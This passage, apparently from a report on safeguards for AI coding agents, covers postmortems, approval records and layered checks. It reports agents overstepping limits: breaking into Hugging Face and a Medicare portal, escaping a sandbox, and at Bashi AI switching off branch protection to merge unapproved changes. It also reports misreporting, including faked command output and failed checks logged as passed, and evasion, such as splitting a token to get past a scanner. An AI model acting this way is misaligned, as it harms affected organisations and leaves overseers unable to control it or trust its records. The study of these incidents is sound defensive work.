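The deletion also took effect immediately. A hosting company can take a deleted volume offline and keep its contents for, say, seven days. The delay has to be longer than the team might take to notice the deletion, even over a holiday weekend, and the agent's credentials must not allow it to shorten the delay. A confirmation step, which Crane complains was missing, gives little protection in a headless run if the agent can answer it. An action reviewer might block the call, but the measured miss rates are too high to rely on one to protect the only copy of a company's data.

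Finally, the team lost the backups along with the database. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that something destroys the live data and a 1% chance that something destroys the backup. If the two are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one call can destroy both, the chance is 1 in 100, and the backup adds no protection against that call. To keep a backup beyond the agent's reach, the team needs to store it in a separate account, with credentials that let the nightly job add copies but not delete or replace them. The team should also practise restoring from it. If the backup ran at midnight and the deletion happened at four in the afternoon, the team would still lose 16 hours of orders unless it had recorded them elsewhere.

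Rollback can't undo a leaked secret or a sent message, since restoring a backup doesn't stop a stranger from knowing a password. The shop has to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach, and it can hold outgoing customer emails for a few minutes so that a program or person can cancel them.

### Wrong answers that look right

Error monitoring detects a bug only if the bug makes something fail. When the shop charges €10.12 instead of €10.13, the page still loads, the payment goes through, and the server records a success.

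Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own products, where a poor answer from a model is still a valid response. RSS Parrot's *Anthropic Engineering Blog*, an automated copy of the company's feed, summarises a September 2025 report on three bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse and took time to fix.

Monitoring the shop's order totals wouldn't catch an error this small, because totals ordinarily vary far more than that between customers. Suppose the average order is €50, with a standard deviation of about €40. Even if every order came out one cent too low, the canary would need nearly 200 million orders to detect the shift with the same reliability as before. Monitoring totals can reveal larger errors, such as a missing discount or a price in the wrong currency.

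Running both versions on the same orders removes that variation. The shop can send a copy of each order to the new version, compare the two totals and discard the new version's result. The first order with a half-cent price would then produce a one-cent difference. The copy must not charge the customer or change the stock records, which takes some work to arrange. The comparison can't determine which total is correct, and many releases change results on purpose. In a headless run, the pipeline would have to stop on any difference not listed in the change's description.

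Anthropic has also tried using models to detect subtler problems. According to @IT, Scion's developers have Claude monitor individual components from Slack channels, and these monitors, called "superfans", detect small problems that people used to overlook. This could help with faults that no fixed limit covers, if someone has told the model the relevant rules, such as how the shop rounds.

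## Postmortems and turning failures into new checks

Suppose someone in the shop's accounts department eventually notices the missing cents. The shop can restore the old rounding rule within an hour, but the checks that let the library update through haven't changed, so another update could cause a similar problem the next night. Companies write postmortems to work out why a failure happened and how to prevent a repeat.

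A postmortem usually contains a timeline, the causes, the signals that people or programs missed, and a list of actions. Each action needs a named owner and a deadline. The shop's postmortem might look like this.

| Part | What the shop writes |
|---|---|
| Timeline | The agent starts the update at 02:00, and every shopper has it by 04:00. An accountant finds the difference 23 days later. |
| Causes | No test used a price with half a cent. The AI reviewer didn't have the release notes. The auto-approval rule treated a pricing library as low-risk. |
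| Missed signals | The release notes mentioned the new rule, and two customers asked about a one-cent difference. |
| Actions | An engineer adds the missing test by Friday. The release manager changes the auto-approval rule by the end of the month. |

If the shop stopped at the missing test, the next change in a pricing library could get through in the same way.

### When nobody remembers the decision

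If a colleague had approved the update, the shop could ask him what he read and why he thought it was safe. Without a human approver, the shop has to work this out from the agent's prompt, its commands and their output, the material the AI reviewer received, the test results, and the auto-approval rule as it stood that night. The person who wrote the rule had decided that library updates were low-risk, and the postmortem should include their reasons.

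Asking the agent to explain what it did adds little to a postmortem because it writes the explanation afterwards, as happened at PocketOS. A new session has no information about an earlier one except the text someone gives it.

Rerunning the AI reviewer on the same pull request is more useful. If it misses the rounding change in all 20 reruns, it probably needs more information, and a second review wouldn't help. If it misses the change in 8 of 20, the shop was partly unlucky. Two independent reviews would both miss it only about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Rerunning the reviewer this way works only while the same version of the model is available.

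Investigators faced the same problem on a much larger scale after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had approved the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a postmortem that month. It also reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, jointly published a 91-page one.

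METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The transcripts didn't show when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve.

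They also tested whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. The result suggested that the agents in their transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages, although most of the transcripts had small gaps.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of at least one command. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may refer to different logs. Either way, a team that depends on logs for its postmortems should store them where the agent can't write.

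OpenAI set limits on the outside inquiry. It chose the dates, agreed the seven questions with the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers therefore have outside evidence of what the agents did, but have to rely on OpenAI's explanation of why its staff didn't stop them sooner.

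The second report was still useful because it gives a different motive for the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents could work out the expected answers within hours, and seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hiding the solutions better might prevent attacks meant to find them, but would do little about attacks meant to study the scorer. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also describes many agents continuing because they thought the right answer wouldn't be enough to pass.

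### Agents that investigate agents

Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One left a lot of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review the case, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents had approved it.

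About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reporting on itself. METR didn't notice any lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have. It believes a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people couldn't have covered this much material in the time available.

METR gives no error rate for its analysis agents. Anthropic's median of 14 minutes for Claude's first analysis of an incident measures speed, not accuracy. A company could measure accuracy by giving an agent the original logs from 50 old incidents whose causes people have established. If the agent identified 40 of the causes, its accuracy would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The company should count invented details separately, since an analysis can name the right cause and still contain false statements.

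Until a company has figures like these, an agent can draft the timeline and link each entry to the log line that supports it. A person can then check the links and decide what caused the failure and what actions to take.

### From a note to a rule the agent can't change

A postmortem prevents the same failure only if the actions that follow it change what happens next time. The shop could act on its rounding problem in several ways.

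| Form | At the shop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the agent's instructions | "Check release notes for changes to rounding" | The agent forgets the note, misreads it or gives priority to another instruction |
| Test | €10.125 must become €10.13 | The agent changes the expected price, or a different amount goes wrong |
| Rule outside the agent's control | A named person must approve changes to the pricing tests or the version of the pricing library | Harmless updates have to wait, and an administrator can switch the rule off |

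A note to the agent is the weakest fix because it works only if the agent remembers, understands and follows it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. One model was told to post its results only to Slack. The project's instructions called for a pull request on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and used it to open the pull request.

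Even an agent that remembers an instruction may ignore it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably outside their task, then carried on. Written instructions are still quick to add, which may be why 35 of 45 corrections at one startup existed only as text.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its product's standard instructions and surrounding software could together reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The experiments didn't measure the two effects separately. If about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, as METR estimates, a hundredfold reduction would still have left about 7, and agents were sharing their discoveries.

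A test doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The shop should first run it on the faulty version to make sure it fails, then on the corrected version to make sure it passes. The shop also needs a rule that keeps the agent from rewriting the expected price.

A rule can be too narrow even if the agent cannot change it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over a server that supplied software packages to its test environment. It removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet through the new server by another route. The fixes blocked the first attack, but agents could still reach a server with internet access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed the server from that environment.

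### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Sometimes the proposed action is to put a person back into the process. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done this after a series of outages. Junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes and noted that safeguards for new uses of generative AI weren't fully established.

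Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it did not require junior and mid-level engineers to get this approval, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. In a blog post quoted by Fortune, Amazon attributed that one incident to "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the briefing, reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

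The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but the dispute shows why people writing a postmortem need to identify the cause correctly before choosing an action. If AI-written changes were causing outages, requiring a senior engineer's approval might have stopped some of them. If the cause was an old wiki page, that requirement wouldn't have fixed the problem, and Amazon would have done better to correct the page and have the agent show the date of its source.

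Amazon had a similar dispute over an outage the previous December. Its coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a production environment, according to Last Week in AWS, a commentator's blog. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and denied that AI autonomy was the problem. The Stack reports that Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to production. This is consistent with Amazon's explanation, since a reviewer could notice that a role has too much access. But narrower permissions would address the stated cause more directly, and they would work even when no reviewer is available.

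A sign-off rule also depends on senior engineers having time to read the changes, and reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied seemed to lack that time. Amazon hasn't published figures on whether its reviews caught faults.

### OpenAI turns failures into tests

During limited internal use at OpenAI, a model designed to work alone for long periods did things that the company's existing tests hadn't revealed, including opening the unwanted pull request. In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text.

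OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the observed failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. An action reviewer could judge each step acceptable without noticing their combined effect. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. In one miss, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the reruns, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or the share of unwanted actions caught.

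Replaying old failures is a sensible way to test whether a monitor catches repeats, but it may overstate how well the monitor handles new failures. OpenAI could get a better estimate by designing the monitor around half the failures and testing it on the other half. It should also run the monitor on ordinary sessions to count false alarms. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

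OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, and reported no serious circumvention since. On the same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding, and it had not yet applied what it learned there about persistent models to its hacking tests, which ran without the safeguards used in its products.

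### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists some of the signals OpenAI missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's report doesn't give their reasons.

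When the server failed on 4 July, the leaders handling the response didn't realise how important the agents' communication was, even though other people at OpenAI had seen it. They treated the failure as a security breach in one server. A shared list of unusual agent behaviour might have helped them connect the three warnings.

OpenAI now expects the responsible teams to pause an activity if its monitoring system pages them and they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools to stop tests across its systems and working out who has the authority to order a pause.

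The behaviour behind the 27 June alert was real, so under the new rule staff should have paused the test two weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. Another alert came on 19 July at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A pause within an hour of that alert would have come before agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems at 14:43.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used lessons from this incident to make the monitoring better at recognising such behaviour. The claim is therefore better evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat than that it would catch an unfamiliar failure. The published plan doesn't name an owner or deadline for each action, so outsiders can't easily tell which improvements are late.

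### How long it takes to start learning

A postmortem can't begin until somebody notices the failure. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. That intrusion went unnoticed for much longer than the attack on Hugging Face.

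The Medicare dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages released in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' involvement | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI informs the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
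| Days from entry to notification | 9 | 83 |

Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the intrusion, which it found while searching the records of past runs. Without those records, it might never have known about the intrusion, so searching old logs for similar failures is a good standard step in a postmortem.

The other 29 days passed after OpenAI had documented the intrusion. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. If OpenAI had sent a short warning first, the agency that ran the portal could have started its own investigation much sooner. METR makes a similar argument about public reports. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a narrow initial investigation could provide the basic facts quickly, while a full one would need staff interviews, complete transcripts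 and the ability to rerun the models.

OpenAI emailed its notification to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. A company whose agents can reach other people's systems should decide in advance whom to notify of an incident.

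Delay is harmful in a pipeline because the same faulty rule keeps approving changes. If the shop's auto-approval rule approves one bad change a day, a 54-day delay lets through 54 bad changes before anyone starts the analysis.

### Near misses and acts that can't be undone

A postmortem can only prevent a failure from happening again, and only if somebody noticed it. That is acceptable for a minor failure such as a wrong button colour, but not for one that does permanent damage the first time. For example, a postmortem couldn't reverse the disclosure when OpenAI's model made a private method public in an unwanted pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same public benchmark cite it.

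A software team can analyse blocked actions without waiting for damage, just as aviation and healthcare have reporting systems for near misses as well as accidents. In OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, the reviewer denied only 7 of 10,000 actions, few enough for a person to read them all. METR (2026) grades agent incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. A team could use the same two measures to decide which blocked actions deserve a full postmortem.

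This works best when the near miss resembles the later failure and somebody has the authority to act on it. The alert on 27 June met the first condition, but the test continued. A team also can't learn from blocked actions about a dangerous command that the reviewer approves every time.

Near misses can therefore make a damaging first failure less likely, but they can't guarantee a warning beforehand. The shop can tolerate learning about rounding from a wrong price, but sending its customer list to a stranger would be too harmful a way to learn about data leaks, so a person should approve any action that would send the list outside the company.

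## Proving who approved a change

If the shop requires a person to approve certain changes, it needs a way to show later that the person did. An approval allows a change to merge, and afterwards it is evidence that someone with authority accepted the change. A customer, an auditor or the shop's own accounts department may rely on that evidence.

On GitHub, the evidence of who approved a change consists of an account name, the version the account approved, the verdict and the time. Anyone reading it has to assume that the account stands for a person. If a coding agent can log in as a developer, that assumption fails, but the record looks the same.

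### A controlled process or a second person

Separation of duties is common in accounting, where the person who enters an invoice may not also pay it. This stops a dishonest employee from stealing money without help and gives a colleague a chance to notice an honest mistake. In software, the rule keeps one programmer from changing what customers pay without someone else's approval.

Outside rules don't always go that far. Some require a controlled process, in which a company tests and approves each change in set steps. Others require a second person. A pipeline without a human approver may be able to meet the first requirement but can't meet the second.

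SOC 2 is an audit that many software companies undergo to show customers how they protect data. Auditors use criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Criterion CC8.1, on change management, requires a company to authorise, document, test, approve and carry out changes to meet its objectives. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) adds more detailed "points of focus", such as approval before a change goes live and a procedure for emergencies. None of the points under CC8.1 mentions a second person, and auditors don't have to assess every point.

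The AICPA revised the points of focus for its Trust Services Criteria in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists two new points on change management, about software patches and resilience. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* stresses that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. Because accounting firms describe the revision differently, a company that plans to use automated approvals should ask its auditor about them before the audit.

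METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) describes a control requiring every change to be authorised, documented, tested, reviewed and approved before it reaches production. The control doesn't specify that the reviewer must be someone other than the author. The auditor found METR's controls suitably designed, but a Type 1 report covers only their design on one date. A Type 2 report would also cover whether METR had followed them.

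SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains, is more explicit. Its *Source* defines four levels of control over a team's code. At Level 3, the team must enforce its chosen controls continuously. At Level 4, two "trusted persons", defined as authorised humans, must agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. A team may exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, GitHub's program for updating libraries, provided no single person can alter the robot's identity or code. The shop's agent does similar work to Dependabot, but its behaviour also depends on its prompt and whatever text it reads, so it might not qualify.

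Companies that handle payment cards must follow a standard called PCI DSS, which requires a review of custom software before release, according to Cloudaware. If the review is manual, someone other than the author must do it and management must approve the result, according to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*. Neither condition applies to an automated review. However, the company still needs documented approval from "authorized parties" for each production change, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, and its assessor would have to decide whether a program can be an authorised party.

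Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, often because of their use, such as screening job applicants or judging an individual's creditworthiness. Writing and merging code isn't one of those uses, so the article doesn't cover an ordinary coding pipeline. It could matter to a software company that used AI to rate its engineers' performance from their pull requests, because that system could be high-risk, and it would matter to one that built a high-risk product. Once the duties apply, people must be able to oversee that product while it is in use, but Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each merge. The Act's separate rules on quality management would affect how the company develops the product.

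### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup, analyses borrowers' financial documents for credit funds. Its prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It chose to offer a second person's approval of each change as its evidence for CC8.1, the change-management criterion, though CC8.1 didn't require such approvals.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how good the evidence of approval was at one company. It compares GitHub's records of all 786 pull requests the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026 with saved transcripts of agent sessions. Manji is the company's technical lead, and much of the study concerns his own GitHub account.

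Bashi AI has three engineers, including Manji. Agents had worked on at least 229 of the 786 pull requests, and probably on 657. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges, while another reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. No agent had its own GitHub account, and the sessions mostly used Manji's, which could also change the branch protection settings.

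Under the company's rule, a change could enter the main branch or production only after an account other than the author's had approved it and the required check had passed. Enforcement became stricter over three periods.

| Period | Enforcement | Merges | Had both approval and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | On, but switched off for individual merges | 59 | 41 |
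| Enforced, from 3 October | On throughout | 273 | 267 |

The table leaves out 63 library updates by a bot. In the enforced period, 263 of the 273 merges went into the main branch, and all 263 had the required approval and check. The six merges that lacked one or both went into working branches, which the rule didn't cover.

Of the 263 changes, 71 (27%) had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work. Yet an auditor who saw only the 263 changes would probably conclude that separation of duties was working.

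### Checking each merge again

Branch protection should guarantee an approval and a passing check, but only on protected branches while it is switched on. Manji therefore wrote a four-step program that uses GitHub's records to check every merge for both, whatever the settings were at the time.

1. Find the last commit in the pull request, which is the version that merged.
2. Look for an approval of that exact commit, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and it must still be in force.
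3. Find the runs of the required check on that commit that started before the merge, and take the most recent. It must have succeeded, and finished before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if it meets both conditions.

Matching the exact commit rules out outdated approvals even where GitHub wasn't set to cancel them. Comparing the times prevents a check that passed after a merge from being used to justify it. The program also retrieves every attempt at a check because GitHub returns only the latest by default, so a rerun could hide an earlier failure.

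One typical pull request changed 922 lines, and all four of its original commits had agent markers. It passed the required check, but a script then updated the branch with the latest main code. This added a commit, so the earlier result no longer applied to the final version. Another account approved the new version, the check passed on it, and Manji's account merged it about 40 seconds later. This merge passes the test, though the records don't show who decided to approve or merge it.

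Testing all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could easily run the program every night.

### Switching off the rule

The worst failures came from agents that could change the rule they were working under. On 25 September, one agent session extended the approval rule to administrators at 12:59, and another removed it at 14:03. The second session and its helpers then merged nine pull requests without approval before restoring the rule at 16:19.

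On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. Starting the next day, during an emergency security repair that the company had logged, scripts turned enforcement off before individual merges and back on afterward. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

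In the transition period, 17 merges into the main branch or production broke the rule. Thirteen were approved afterwards and four never were. Manji expects an auditor to treat the two groups differently, since SOC 2 allows for emergency changes and a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure is better than none. The program fails all 17, so someone still has to decide which failures the emergency excuses. SLSA is stricter about such gaps, and a team that switches a control off has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later version.

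Looking only at the current settings wouldn't have revealed any of this, because a ten-second gap leaves the same settings in place afterwards.

### Failed checks recorded as passed

On 1 October, enforcement was off for the security repair, so the merge script was the only remaining safeguard. It merged four pull requests, and the company's change log recorded them as passed. Three had failed the required check, and the check had not started on the fourth when the script merged it.

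The script had read each pull request's combined status instead of the required check's result on the exact commit. The combined status became misleading after someone or something reran a failed job. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. The log, which agents had helped write, was still wrong.

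Bashi AI changed the script to read the named check on the final commit, one of the few remedies in the study that the company has put into use.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Agents built a redesign of the company's website interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. On 14 October, an engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. The coordinating agent then merged the upper seven, each into the one below, in 58 seconds.

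Each merge changed the pull request below it. By the time the agent reached that pull request, the existing approval applied to an outdated version, and the required check hadn't started on the new version. These are four of the eight merges, with times in UTC.

| Pull request | Merged into | Merged at | Check started at | Approval covers merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1345, top of the stack | Working branch | 17:16:47 | 16:21:21 | Yes |
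| #1344 | Working branch | 17:16:56 | 17:27:29 | No |
| #1338 | Working branch | 17:17:45 | 17:28:40 | No |
| #1337, bottom of the stack | Main branch | 18:06:44 | 18:06:05 | Yes |

Six of the seven quick merges fail the test. All six later passed their checks, and they didn't break the company's rule, which covered only the main branch and production. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, entered the main branch through #1337. On that pull request, GitHub cancelled the old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the check passed before the merge.

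Combining work first and then checking the result is a reasonable design. But the engineer had approved each part less than an hour earlier, and may not have read the combined change closely. Someone counting approvals in the stack's history could also mistake the six outdated ones for valid evidence.

### The decisions behind the 71 approvals

Manji made the decision himself for some of the 71 approvals through his account, and had an agent submit them. For others, he left the decision to an agent with instructions to review the change critically. He didn't record which was which, and GitHub stores both as ordinary approvals from his account, so nobody can now determine how many of the 71 were human decisions.

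This is still a serious problem when a second person is required to approve each change, because the company has to show that the person made the decision. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. He proposes telling the auditor about approvals like these and backing each with a record that a person with authority was responsible for the decision. Bashi AI has no such records for the 71 merges.

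The other 192 merges had an approval from one of the two engineers' accounts, but Manji didn't have transcripts from their computers. One engineer reported in a survey that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then checks the findings and decides what to post. By this account, the approvals involve a person's judgment, but that person may not have read every line.

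Many of the 192 changes might also fall short of SLSA's Level 4. Manji's agents opened 185 of them, and an engineer's account approved them. Two people took part if Manji counts as the author because he started the agents. If the agent counts as the author, at most one person did, and SLSA would require another human reviewer.

Both engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the changed lines. One found a test that failed in three of five local runs although the automated check had passed. An approval record doesn't show whether the reviewer looked beyond the changed lines, so a team that needs to know has to ask reviewers to note what they checked.

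The records can also hide a reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two pull requests on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted these as full approvals, and Manji's account merged both without the fix. If the engineer had requested changes instead, GitHub would have blocked the merges until the engineer was satisfied.

### A study by the owner of the account

Manji directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper. Claude, the model behind the agents, helped with the analysis and the writing. The two engineers work for him, which may have softened their answers. The company can't release its code or the transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the study.

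However, the main findings don't make him look good, and GitHub's records support many of them independently of his memory. He also hand-checked a random sample of 15 approvals and 15 merges that he had traced to particular agent commands, and found one error, in a merge.

The study covers one repository, three people and only two weeks of full enforcement, so its 27% isn't an estimate of how often agents approve changes elsewhere. It shows that a repository can meet its approval rule on every merge into the main branch while nobody can say who made more than a quarter of the decisions. No auditor has assessed the records, so Manji's expectations about an audit are untested.

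### Who merges and who decides on public GitHub

Public data can't easily show how common this is. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools, mostly from mid-2025. Accounts that looked automated carried out 54 of the merges, or 0.24%. A person had reviewed the change in 33 of these, and the other 21 had no recorded review.

Even those 21 may reflect human decisions. For example, a person could have set up a rule to merge any change that passed its tests. Chung and Hassan point out that the logs record who executed a merge but not who decided on it, so they treat 21 as the most that agents could have decided by themselves.

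The Bashi AI study suggests that 21 may not be an upper limit. Chung and Hassan classified accounts by type and name, so an agent using a developer's login would count as a person. In the last two periods at Bashi AI, Manji's account made 317 merges, not counting the bot's library updates. Agents had issued the merge command or set up automatic merging for at least 286 of them, but Chung and Hassan's method would presumably attribute all 317 to a human.

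Other studies have found that agents' changes often leave little evidence of a decision. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by the account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of people's. In *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. About a third of the rejected agent pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) had no visible reason for the rejection.

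None of these figures measures how often people made a decision, because people can decide without leaving a record. For a private company that needs evidence, an unrecorded decision causes much the same difficulty as one that was never made.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Bashi AI usually responded to agents' mistakes by writing another instruction. On 19 August, an agent told to research and report, and explicitly to take no action, merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team discovered the merges through a routine query, not through the agent's report.

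Between 21 September and 8 October, the team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced 3 of them and partly enforced 7. The other 35 existed only as text in files that a later session might not receive. A model helped classify the corrections and nobody independently checked the results, so these counts could be slightly off.

Manji recommends enforcing limits through accounts and permissions instead. Most of these remedies were still proposals when he finished the study.

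| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status at Bashi AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts for agents | Agents' actions appear under a person's name | Planned, untested |
| Approvals that count only from named people | An agent's approval satisfies the rule | Planned, untested |
| Protection settings that only people can change | Agents switch off enforcement | Planned, untested |
| A record of who made each decision | Nobody can tell who decided | Proposed, untested |
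| Logging every change to the protection settings | Short gaps in enforcement leave no trace | Proposed, untested |
| Merge scripts that read the exact required check | Failed checks count as passed | In use |
| Running the four-step test on a schedule | Merges get past the rule unnoticed | Run once, for the study |

On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so an agent with its own account could still give the approval that should come from a colleague. A team can prevent this by requiring approval from the code's designated owners and listing only people as owners. An agent could still get around this rule by logging in as one of those people, so the team must also remove people's credentials from its agents.

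Agents don't need administrator rights to write code. Without those rights, a session would have to ask a person before skipping an approval, and that person could refuse or record an exception. GitHub can also require approval of the final version from someone other than the person who last pushed code. Manji hasn't tested whether this rule would have blocked some of the 71 merges, because the answer depends on how GitHub treats an automatic branch update.

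Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, and Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the organisation's audit log. So Manji had to reconstruct past protection settings from the surviving transcripts and the change log that had recorded four failed checks as passes. A company preparing for an audit should copy transcripts, check results and settings changes to storage where its agents can't edit or delete them.

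That storage won't show who approved a change unless someone records it. A useful entry would give the person's name, the exact version approved, what they examined and any conditions. It has to come through a channel that no agent can use, such as a confirmation on the approver's own phone, because an agent could otherwise write "approved by the release manager" itself. Having a person decide on the 71 changes would have meant about five decisions a day. That seems manageable for a team of three, though the time needed depends on how carefully they read.

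No person approved the shop's 2 a.m. library update, so the shop shouldn't record it under an engineer's name. The entry should name the auto-approval rule and the person who authorised that rule, and link to the evidence engineers would use in a postmortem. Such an entry could be good evidence of a controlled process. But if the shop has promised its customers that a second person approves every change, the entry also shows that the shop broke that promise.

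## How the checks combine, and what none of them covers

The new rounding rule in the shop's library update got past the tests, an AI reviewer, an auto-approval rule and a canary release. Teams use several checks because a later one can catch what an earlier one missed. This helps less when the checks miss the same faults.

### Three checks that miss 20%, 30% and 50%

Suppose the tests miss 20% of faults, the AI reviewer misses 30%, and the canary release misses 50%. If they fail independently, a miss by one check makes a miss by another no more likely. The share of faults that gets past all three is then

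0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%.

Now suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all three checks, as the rounding change was, while each check's overall miss rate stays the same. Of every 100 faults, the tests still miss 20, but 10 of those are the invisible ones, so they miss only 10 of the other 90. The reviewer misses 20 of those 90 and the canary misses 40. If the checks are independent on the visible faults, the share that gets through is

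0.10 + 0.90 × (10/90) × (20/90) × (40/90) ≈ 0.11

or 11%, nearly four times as much.

The shop could add a fourth check. The table gives the number of faults that get through out of every 1,000.

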